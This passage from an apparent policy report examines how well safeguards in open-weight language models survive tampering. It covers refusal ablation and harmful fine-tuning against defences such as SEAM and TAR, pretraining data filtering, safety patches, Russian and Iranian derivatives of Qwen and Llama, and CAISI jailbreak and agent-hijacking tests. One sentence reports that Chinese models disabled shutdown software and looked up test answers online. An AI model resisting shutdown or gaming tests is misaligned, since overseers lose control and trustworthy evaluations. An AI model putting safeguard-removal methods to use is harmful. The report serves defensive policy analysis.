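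Some of these defences work against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them and tested them against an attack with little training and very little harmful data. Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the Llama base model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, every tuned version scored at least 0.82. This kind of training may therefore stop careless or brief tampering in some models. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removal burdensome.

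### Models that break when someone tampers with them

SEAM, a self-destructing safeguard, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. A small step of harmful fine-tuning of size η moves the weights by −η × g_h, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about:

−η × (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains a model so that the gradients for harmful fine-tuning and for ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers then makes it worse at ordinary tasks. This holds for small steps near the released weights, but the opposition may weaken as fine-tuning moves the model further from them.

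The trap also works only if someone trains the model on harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues point out that pretrained models already contain a great deal of harmful knowledge, so someone removing safeguards often only needs to uncover it. They tested SEAM and TAR against two changes that take little compute and no training, including refusal ablation. The table shows the share of harmful requests from three public test sets that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after ablation.

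| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more before ablation but gave it little protection afterwards. TAR did better, though its HarmBench result is doubtful because another comparison in the same paper gives 77% for what appears to be the same test. The figures also overstate what one attempt would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions answered it. They also trained both safeguards themselves, so the inventors' own versions might perform differently.

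Kuo and colleagues then added ablation to the attacks used in training. This reduced by 10% to 20% the success of changes that need little compute, so most of the problem remained. They also found that the safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found a similar result in a smaller Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Changes that involved no training substantially increased the model's harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test several levels of tampering before release, because resistance to harmful fine-tuning is weak evidence of resistance to changes that take fewer resources.

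### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where someone who removes the refusals can reach it. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from ever acquiring that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without the documents that a filter had linked to dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications.

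The filter first checked every document for terms on a list. About 92% of pretraining documents passed. The strictest version removed all the rest. Another version used a small classifier to reconsider the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers then asked the models biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare a list of possible answers, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences.

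The filtered models also withstood accidental changes. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject, since a downstream developer cannot accidentally restore knowledge the model never had. Filtering also protects models built on a base model.

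This is the strongest evidence for any built-in safeguard, but the protection is limited. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The biology data set they used is part of a collection of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly hazardous data might be much harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it someone would need to remove the safeguard.

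A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models resist this too, but no combination of safeguards withstood hostile fine-tuning together with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little in such cases, because a person with the search tool could read the documents directly. The model may add more, however, when the person needs help understanding them.

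They also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subject. This brought no clear benefit beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, possibly because the false documents still familiarised the models with biology and helped them guess.

Filtering has drawbacks that standard tests may miss. The filters erred on the side of removing too much, including harmless documents, so a legitimate biologist might find the model less useful. The test models were also small, had no instruction tuning and were weaker than other open models of their size. Larger models may learn more from fewer mentions of a subject, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need stricter filtering. Cybersecurity may be particularly hard to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

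O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading AI companies have also mentioned filtering their pretraining text. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, a less encouraging result than that of O'Brien and colleagues' own experiment. It is hard to tell why, because developers often don't document how much text they removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models against real-world misuse as a key gap in the evidence.

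### Safety content in pretraining

Filtering works less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out harmful text and added safety material. The filtered models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. If so, filtering could prevent a model from explaining a laboratory technique but would not make it refuse to write a scam email.

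An alternative to filtering training data is to add text that encourages good behaviour. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, describes an experiment in alignment pretraining, in which researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. The models' misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in the last 10% of pretraining, so a developer could apply the method to a partly trained model. Filtering at that stage would be too late, because the model would already have learned the unwanted facts.

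The Counterfactual suggests that alignment at this depth might be harder to remove, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that it survives the developer's usual later training. The experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, described in the first section, provides similar evidence.

Deliberate removal of safeguards is a harder test, and the results are discouraging. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also tested SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, a model with safety pretraining, and found that it gave substantially more harmful answers after changes that took little effort and no training. Safety content in pretraining therefore looks more promising as protection against accidental loss of safeguards than against deliberate removal.

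### Helping a developer who wants to keep safety

A developer who wants to keep a model's refusals can choose the training method, add safety examples and test the result. In that case nobody is trying to remove the safeguard, so it doesn't need to survive every possible change. One of the hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Hossain and colleagues tested, trained with a method called CRL, had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After deliberate attacks, both scored 0.85.

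The most direct approach is to change the fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues do this with safety-preserving fine-tuning, described earlier, which removes the part of each training update that works against refusals. The method kept three models safe during fine-tuning on maths and code. They also tested it on 100 harmful examples, to simulate a customer uploading bad data to a fine-tuning service. The table gives harmful-compliance rates from that test and maths accuracy from a separate run on maths problems.

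| Model | Harmful compliance before | After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data | After safety-preserving fine-tuning | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, safety-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

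All three models stayed almost exactly as safe as before, with hardly any loss in maths. Scores on two tests of general knowledge changed by at most 0.2 points in the maths and code runs. The method needs only one example of a refusal and little extra computation. With four older methods, which mix safety examples into the training, Llama complied with between 4.6% and 25.4% of harmful requests after the same amount of harmful training. After four times as much, it complied with 26.4% to 64.7%.

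In this test, the method preserved whatever safety the parent model had, so Mistral still complied with about a quarter of harmful requests. The results come from the method's inventors, and other defences have done worse when outsiders tested them. The bigger limitation is that whoever runs the training has to include the extra step. This suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who trains the model on their own computer can leave the step out.

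Repairing a model's safeguards after fine-tuning is useful to an organisation that has downloaded a derivative and does not know how its maker trained it. As earlier sections described, retraining on a small number of good examples can undo much of the damage.

Han and Takahashi developed a patch that needs no retraining. They measure the internal safety signal in the original instruct model and package it as a small addition to the weights. An operator can attach the same patch to every derivative of the same parent and detach it later. For models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, making the patch from existing prompts takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

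The table shows the surveyed derivatives' average scores out of 100, with and without the patch. Higher is better in every column, so a lower score on harmless requests means more needless refusals.

| Parent | Harmful requests: parent | Derivatives | Patched | Harmless requests: parent | Derivatives | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
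| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

In all four families, the patched derivatives handled harmful requests better on average than their parents did. They also refused more harmless requests than before patching, especially in the largest family, where the general ability score also fell by 2.5 points. In the other three families, that score held steady or rose slightly.

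The patch worked less well on some models than the averages suggest. Vikhr, the Russian-language derivative, gained only 0.5 points on harmful requests and lost 4.8 on harmless ones. When Han and Takahashi built the patch with a different set of harmless examples, Vikhr gained 1.1 points on harmful requests and 1.2 on harmless ones. An operator would therefore have to test the patch on each model before relying on it.

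On the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, the new patch improved the handling of harmful requests by 8.5 points, compared with 5.8 for SafetyLock and 5.9 for RESTA, two competing repairs. SafetyLock lowered the score on harmless requests by 13.8 points, while RESTA raised it by 1.6, so RESTA may suit a developer who cares most about avoiding needless refusals.

These gains may shrink in practice. Han and Takahashi built the patch from about 60% of the prompts in each test set and tested it on the rest, so the test prompts resembled those used to build it. The judges also disagreed often, which makes small differences unreliable. The method needs a safety-trained parent from the same family, and it cannot add refusals that the parent lacked.

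Han and Takahashi designed the patch for an operator whose users can reach the model only through a chat window or similar service, and they do not claim that it resists someone who has the weights. They also warn that other people could misuse the patch to weaken refusals, and plan to release it in stages. The patch is still much easier to get right than a tamper-resistant model, because it only has to work for an operator who chooses to attach it.

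### Why licences, hosting rules and filters do not bind a private user

A company that serves a closed model can put a filter in front of it, watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures depend on requests passing through the company's computers. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer receives no requests and has no account to close. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but it is a separate program that users can choose not to install, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial to disable.

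A licence can forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards, but to enforce it the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and persuade a court or another authority to act. Private use leaves little evidence of a breach, and the user may live in a country whose courts will not help. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

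A hosting platform's rules apply only to the copies it hosts. Removing a model from a popular platform can make it much less accessible, but people who have already downloaded it can still use their copies.

Licences and hosting rules have some force over organisations that operate in public. A company that sells a product built on an open-weight model has a name, customers and assets, so a licence may well influence what it does. A hosting site can also require better documentation from people who publish there. Like preservation and repair, these measures can support developers who mean to behave responsibly.

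For everyone else, the upstream developer's last effective chance to intervene is before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access, looks for unexpected uses and adjusts its safeguards or release plans. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to consider what a model can do once someone has it, as well as how to control access, though it describes built-in safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding. Testing a model against tampering before release would show how well those safeguards are likely to hold, but according to Casper and colleagues, the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no such tests.

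## What do developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea build on?

Some Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight models, often Alibaba's Qwen, while others say they train their own from scratch. T-pro 2.0, the best-documented adaptation, started from Qwen3-32B and was trained on answers written by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Its developer describes no training stage devoted to safety. Much less is public about Iranian developers, though some have built models on Meta's Llama, and almost nothing is public about North Korean ones.

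Ownership matters because a private bank's model is only indirect evidence about a government program. Sber, which makes GigaChat, is majority-owned by the Russian state. Yandex, best known for its search engine, and T-Technologies, the group that includes T-Bank, are private. Researchers at Moscow State University made RuAdapt, a series of adapted models.

| Model | Developer | Type of developer | Starting weights |
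|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 1.0 | T-Tech (T-Technologies) | Private company | Qwen 2.5 |
| T-pro 2.0 | T-Tech (T-Technologies) | Private company | Qwen3-32B |
| RuadaptQwen3-32B | Moscow State University | State university | Qwen3-32B |
| GigaChat | Sber | State-controlled company | None; Sber says it trained the model from scratch |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | Private company | None, by a competitor's account |
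| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Private company | Unnamed open-source weights (unconfirmed) |

None of these models comes from a ministry, an intelligence service or the armed forces. But they show what Russian engineers find practical, and a state program would probably draw on the same engineers and open-weight models.

### How T-Tech turned Qwen into T-pro 2.0

T-Bank released T-pro 2.0 in July 2025 for free commercial use. Companies can use it to build AI agents, automate office work and process client requests, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025). *T-pro 2.0* (T-Tech's Gen-T team, 2025) describes each stage of the model's training.

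| Stage | What T-Tech did | Amount | What came from other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Took a published model | About 36 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining | The weights of Qwen3-32B |
| New vocabulary | Swapped rarely used tokens for Cyrillic ones | 34,000 tokens | Candidate tokens from four existing vocabularies |
| Midtraining | Continued training on instructions with answers | 40 billion tokens | Final answers written by Qwen3-235B |
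| Fine-tuning | Trained on selected examples | About 500,000 examples, 9 hours on 32 graphics processors | Answers by Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Preference training | Trained the model towards its better answers | 100,000 pairs, 28 hours on 32 graphics processors | A scoring model made from Qwen3-32B |

The Gen-T team does not say whether it started from a base or an instruct version of Qwen3-32B, which matters a good deal for what T-pro could inherit. One remark points towards the instruct version. The team did not train T-pro specifically to use software tools, but expects it to use them about as well as Qwen3-32B or slightly worse. That makes more sense if the parent could already use tools, which base models usually cannot. If the parent was the instruct version, T-pro began with whatever refusal training Alibaba had given that model.

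The change of vocabulary could affect refusals in Russian more than in English. Qwen's original vocabulary splits Russian words into many pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run in Russian. The change raised the share of words on Russian Wikipedia that need at most two tokens from 38% to 60%, while English words split almost exactly as before. T-pro therefore receives a harmful English request in nearly the same form that Qwen learned to refuse, but a Russian one in partly new tokens, whose meaning the model had to learn in midtraining. Nobody has published a test of whether this weakens refusals, and an English-only test could easily miss it.

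Midtraining used about 0.1% as much text as Alibaba's pretraining. Roughly half the tokens were Russian and 36% were English, and the rest were code and matched Russian–English texts. Every example was an instruction with an answer. The Gen-T team also tried mixing in ordinary web text and code, but the version trained only on instructions did better on translated competition maths, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.60 on one test.

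For each example, the team kept the user's request and had Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family, write a new final answer. About 2.2 billion of the 40 billion tokens came from real conversations between users and assistants, and some of those users probably asked for something harmful. T-pro would have learned from any refusals Qwen3-235B wrote, and from any evasive answers to questions about Chinese politics. The paper doesn't give the number of either.

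For fine-tuning, the Gen-T team reduced 14 million published instructions to 468,000. Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 wrote eight answers to each, and the team kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The team had built this reward model by training Qwen3-32B on pairs of answers that another language model had compared. In the team's tests, DeepSeek-V3 was better at judging conversation, and Qwen3-235B was better at judging maths and code. The team also added about 30,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, with solutions from Qwen3-235B. Chinese models therefore supplied the starting weights and the example answers, and helped determine which answers counted as good.

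T-Tech's work improved the model's Russian conversation much more than its reasoning, nearly all of which came with the downloaded weights. On a set of difficult real requests in Russian, T-pro 2.0 scored 72.6 and its parent, Qwen3-32B, scored 59.6. On Russian olympiad maths, T-pro scored 0.541 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.529. On one English maths competition, T-pro did slightly worse than its parent, with 0.765 against 0.808.

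### Does any of this training concern safety?

The paper's ethical statement has one sentence on the subject, in which the Gen-T team reports applying "toxicity and safety filtering during post-training". The filters described in detail in the appendices remove duplicates, balance subjects and difficulty, and discard low-quality or very easy instructions. The appendices do not explain what the safety filter screened for or how much it removed.

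Even a strict filter of this kind would not train a model to refuse requests. Safety is not among the ten categories of midtraining data, which include reasoning, maths, general questions and real chats, or the six fields of fine-tuning data, which range from coding to writing. The preference stage reused the fine-tuning instructions, so it aimed to improve answers to the same kinds of question.

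The only safety score in the paper is for T-Tech's reward model. On a Russian translation of RewardBench 2, a test of how well such models rank answers, it scored 0.89 in the safety category, second among five reward models whose scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. It would therefore probably have preferred a safe answer to any harmful request in the training data. But that preference would have had little effect on refusals if the data contained hardly any harmful requests.

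T-Tech does not report a refusal rate or harmful-compliance rate for T-pro 2.0 itself. Its public demonstration shows T-pro next to Qwen3-32B. The Gen-T team says the demonstration's servers add no content filtering beyond what is built into the models.

T-Tech may have done more on safety than it describes, since some of its midtraining and preference training data is proprietary and it may have tested safety privately. The available evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that T-pro's refusals come mainly from Qwen's weights and answers, and that several rounds of ordinary training may have weakened them. Earlier sections described the same kinds of training making other models less safe, including distillation on harmless instructions in chat format, the format T-Tech also used.

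Outsiders could settle much of this with little effort. T-Tech has published the weights and the 500,000 fine-tuning examples, so anyone can search the examples for refusals. They can also give the same harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, T-pro 2.0 and RuadaptQwen3-32B in Russian and English. Both Russian models are built on Qwen3-32B, so a difference between their responses would show how much T-Tech's and Moscow State University's choices mattered.

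### The warning on the earlier model

T-Tech was more direct about safety with the previous version, *T-pro-it-1.0*. Its model card opens with a warning that the model is meant for further fine-tuning and is not a finished conversational assistant. According to the card, users "are responsible for any additional training and oversight required" to make its answers meet "acceptable ethical and safety standards", and whoever deploys the model in commercial products is solely responsible for that use.

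The training stages on the card fit the warning. T-Tech continued the pretraining of a Qwen 2.5 model on 100 billion tokens, mostly Russian with some English, and then on 40 billion tokens of mixed instructions and ordinary text. It then fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of instructions and used another billion for preference training. The card describes this last stage as "training the model to be helpful" and does not mention harmlessness there.

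The rest of the company's presentation undercuts this honest warning. In announcing the model, T-Technologies (2024) said that any Russian company could now use it for free instead of paying to build its own. The sample code on the model card also sets the model up as a helpful assistant at T-Technologies, the kind of use the warning tells people not to assume it is ready for. A company that copied the code and skipped the warning would get a fluent assistant whose safety nobody had taken responsibility for.

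Developers have also built on T-pro 1.0, whose Hugging Face page lists six fine-tuned versions and 20 compressed ones. A developer who uses one of these is at least two steps away from Alibaba's safety training, and the warning appears on T-pro 1.0's page.

### GigaChat and the claim of training from scratch

Sber's developers, by contrast, say they designed and pretrained GigaChat from scratch for Russian (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, *GigaChat Family*, 2025). The first open version has 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens in its main round of pretraining. If they are right, GigaChat inherited no refusals from a foreign parent model, and all its safety behaviour comes from its pretraining text and Sber's later work.

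"From scratch" describes the weights, so outside influence could still have entered through the data. The web text came from archives collected between 2017 and 2023 and was about 64% English and 26% Russian. Mamedov and colleagues added nine billion tokens of synthetic maths and code, which the model saw several times, but they do not name the models that generated it.

The evidence that later versions have foreign origins is mostly about their design. Developer notes for GigaChat 3, published under the name ai-sage, describe the 702-billion-parameter model as inspired by DeepSeek V3 but trained from scratch on Sber's own data. It uses DeepSeek's arrangement of specialised parts, its compressed form of attention and its method of predicting several tokens at once. Engineers can copy these features from a published paper without using DeepSeek's weights, and a borrowed design would not carry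 over refusals, political views or hidden behaviour.

Test scores gave another reason for doubt. In issue 417 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) noted that the open GigaChat models scored well below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, while the closed ones scored suspiciously well. On a common coding test, the open model scored 0.378 and the closed flagship 0.87. A gap that large could come from a much larger model, training on the test questions, or undisclosed use of someone else's model. Mamedov and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the closed models' results because the data is private.

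Sber's later release makes the innocent explanation more plausible. The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists a score of 80.49% for its base model on the same coding test, ahead of the two DeepSeek base models in the comparison. Sber has published these base weights, so others can repeat the test. It has also published checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. If they go back far enough, researchers could examine them for signs that the model began from someone else's weights. On present evidence, Sber's account of its open models is credible but has not been independently checked, and for the older closed models there is only the company's word.

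Mamedov and colleagues describe a little more safety work than the Gen-T team. Professional trainers wrote and rated the fine-tuning conversations, and safety was one of their criteria, along with accuracy and following instructions. Safety is not among the nine subjects in the breakdown of the 250,000 training items. The paid service also has what the paper calls a "censorship filter", meant to catch inappropriate content. The open weights come without this filter, and their licence allows unrestricted fine-tuning.

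The card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra lists fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but mentions no safety step or refusal test. Sber also publishes the base version, so a downstream developer can avoid whatever safety training the finished model received.

One published measure looks like safety evidence at first sight. Mamedov and colleagues used ruHHH, a Russian test of whether a model can identify honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. These are some of the scores in the "harmless" category:

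| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral AI) | 0.966 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX (closed) | 0.948 |
| Human benchmark | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 0.897 |
| T-lite 1.0 (T-Tech) | 0.862 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 (open) | 0.793 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.793 |
| GigaChat-A3B-base (open) | 0.552 |

A Mistral model scored highest, although the company's smaller instruct model complied with most harmful requests, as the first section described. A model can evidently recognise harmless behaviour without behaving that way. Sber's post-training did have some effect on the open model, since the instruct version scored far higher than the base one. But the scores are weak evidence of how often any of these models would refuse harmful requests.

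### Yandex's models

Most of the evidence on Yandex comes from outside the company. The Gen-T team describes YandexGPT 5 Lite, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as fully pretrained by Yandex and not adapted from another model. Yandex's own researchers call YandexGPT an in-house model in *Yandex Submission to the WMT25 General Machine Translation Task* (Karpachev, Enikeeva et al., 2025). Mamedov and colleagues, who work for a competitor, complain that Yandex discloses too little about its training and that its models are "not fully pre-trained on Russian texts". The quoted phrase could mean only that much of the text was in other languages, which is also true of GigaChat.

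The "llama" tag on Yandex's Hugging Face page for the model refers to its architecture, so that standard software can load the files. The tag does not prove that the model was built on one of Meta's, because many developers use the same architecture for models they have trained themselves.

Yandex released two versions of YandexGPT 5 Lite that differ in safety training. According to d-economy.ru, the pretrained version went through no alignment stage, and users have to train it for their own purposes. The instruct version has "basic ethical settings", which developers can strengthen. That description is vague, but a Russian developer can choose the pretrained version, which has no refusal training.

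Alice AI LLM, the large model behind Yandex's assistant, may be built on another developer's open-weight model. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* (2026), a catalogue entry, describes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and states that Yandex began with open-source weights, then ran full pretraining and fine-tuning on its own data. The entry names neither the parent model nor a source, so the claim still needs confirmation. If it is correct, Yandex has moved from training its own small model to building its main product on someone else's. It is impossible to estimate how much of the parent's safety training would survive, because "full pretraining" could mean anything from a little extra training to trillions of tokens.

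### What Russian businesses use

Cloud traffic shows what Russian businesses use, as opposed to what Russian companies announce. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), drawing on the business daily Kommersant, gives figures from Yandex AI Studio, where businesses pay to use language models. These are the shares of all the tokens it processed in the first half of 2026:

| Models | Share of tokens |
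|---|---|
| Yandex's own | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, United States) | 7.5% |
| Others | 3.8% |

The two Chinese families together handled 34.7% of the traffic, more than four times the share of OpenAI's open model. The 54% for Yandex's own models may include Alice AI. If it does, and Alice descends from foreign weights, models with a foreign parent handled well over the 42% of traffic that the table implies.

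MWS Cloud, a Russian platform owned by the telecoms company MTS, also reports rapid growth, with use of Chinese models 11 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Qwen came first, followed by Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Cloud.ru, which was part of Sber's group until 2022, said only that Chinese models make up a significant part of demand.

Market participants attribute this growth to the fact that Chinese models now come close to American ones, cost less, and are easier for customers in Russia to pay for because sanctions keep many Western companies away. Adapting a model is also cheaper and quicker than training one. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), the industry expert Maxim Bolotskikh says that a growing number of Russian companies are adapting existing models, although some large companies lack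 the skills to do so. The same article describes limited access to computing power as the main constraint on Russian AI.

T-Tech's tests suggest how much starting from a foreign model can help. On translated problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.704, compared with 0.102 for Sber's GigaChat 2 Max and 0.062 for YandexGPT 5 Pro. The comparison favours T-pro, because its developers ran the tests and it can reason at length before answering. GigaChat's developers list long reasoning as a weakness of their models. Even so, the gap helps explain why a company with a few dozen graphics processors would start from Qwen.

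These figures cover only commercial customers of a few cloud platforms, so they exclude any ministry or military unit that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The platforms may also apply their own filters, so the same Qwen model may behave differently there than on a private machine.

### State and military users

The clearest documented military derivative of an open-weight model is ChatBIT, a Chinese model that Reuters reported on in November 2024. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had described it in a paper that June. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, aiming to build a tool that could gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

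The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put the model into service. Meta, whose licence prohibited military uses and espionage, said the use was unauthorised.

ChatBIT's safety behaviour is unknown. Zhang and colleagues badly weakened a later Llama model's refusals by training it on harmless coding data. The military dialogues, a dataset of similar size, could well have had a comparable effect, even if ChatBIT's researchers never set out to remove refusals.

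The best evidence that a Russian state body has used an open-weight model comes from malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a program called LAMEHUG that sent requests to a Qwen coding model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands the model wrote. CERT-UA attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the model as Alibaba had released it, without adapting it, which suggests that an operator with a narrow task may not need to build a derivative.

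### Iran

In March 2025 Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform and described it as based on open-source technology. Open-source models suit a country under sanctions because a downloaded model keeps working even if a foreign company closes the country's accounts. But the term "open source" doesn't indicate which developer or version the platform builds on, so outsiders can't tell from that description what safety training it started with. The platform's current condition is also uncertain because of damage from the 2026 war.

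Published Persian models have clearer origins. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind (2024) by adding 10,000 Persian tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and training the model on nearly two billion tokens of Persian text. Part AI, an Iranian company, made Dorna by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama 3 on Persian data.

The difference in starting points matters because Dorna began from a model with Meta's safety training, which then had to survive fine-tuning in another language. PersianMind went through the same kind of vocabulary change as T-pro 2.0, on a much smaller scale. Both models show that Iranian developers had adapted American models by 2024 despite sanctions, but neither is evidence of what the Iranian state runs.

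### North Korea

No North Korean language model has a publicly documented parent model. A January 2024 study by Hyuk Kim for 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, found that the country's scientists had published machine-learning research on subjects including war-gaming and nuclear reactor safety. These specialised systems are little evidence of which language models, if any, North Korean developers adapt.

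AI companies have reported that North Korean operators use models built by others. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described a North Korean group that used OpenAI's service to research experts on the country and draft text for phishing emails. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities.

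Reports based on the requests AI companies see are bound to overrepresent closed models, because neither Alibaba nor Meta would see requests to a copy of Qwen or Llama running in Pyongyang. The absence of a known North Korean derivative is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Identifying the model a derivative came from would require captured files, a defector's account or a careless publication.

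## Does an aligned starting point make a state program safer?

An aligned starting point probably makes a state program a little safer at first, because the model refuses some openly malicious requests, but the program can remove that protection cheaply. It may not need to, since GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models of 2026, refused most cyber requests when the user stated a malicious purpose but never refused to help develop an attack when the user didn't. There is less reason to expect inherited safety training to stop a program from losing control of its AI, since released Chinese models have disabled shutdown software and gone online for test answers. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, which limits what such a program can do today but leaves everyone else little time to prepare.

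### How safe are the Chinese models to begin with?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

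CAISI's announcement was also an argument for buying American, and the Commerce Secretary used it to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Still, the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason.

Newer Chinese models have done better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, much as a state program would, so the results are a good guide to what such a program starts with.

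| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 long tasks to build a working attack on a software flaw | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Publicly known attacks for hijacking an agent | None succeeded |

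The first two results suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how the user describes the task. A model has some reason to help build attacks on software flaws, because security professionals also build them to show that a flaw is serious. But a hostile intelligence service can describe its task in the same neutral terms.

The American models in these safeguard tests ran with their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its training. Some of the difference therefore comes from filters, which a derivative of an American model would not inherit either. The biology test measured how fully a model answered and did not check whether the answers were correct. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompts and did not alter the weights.

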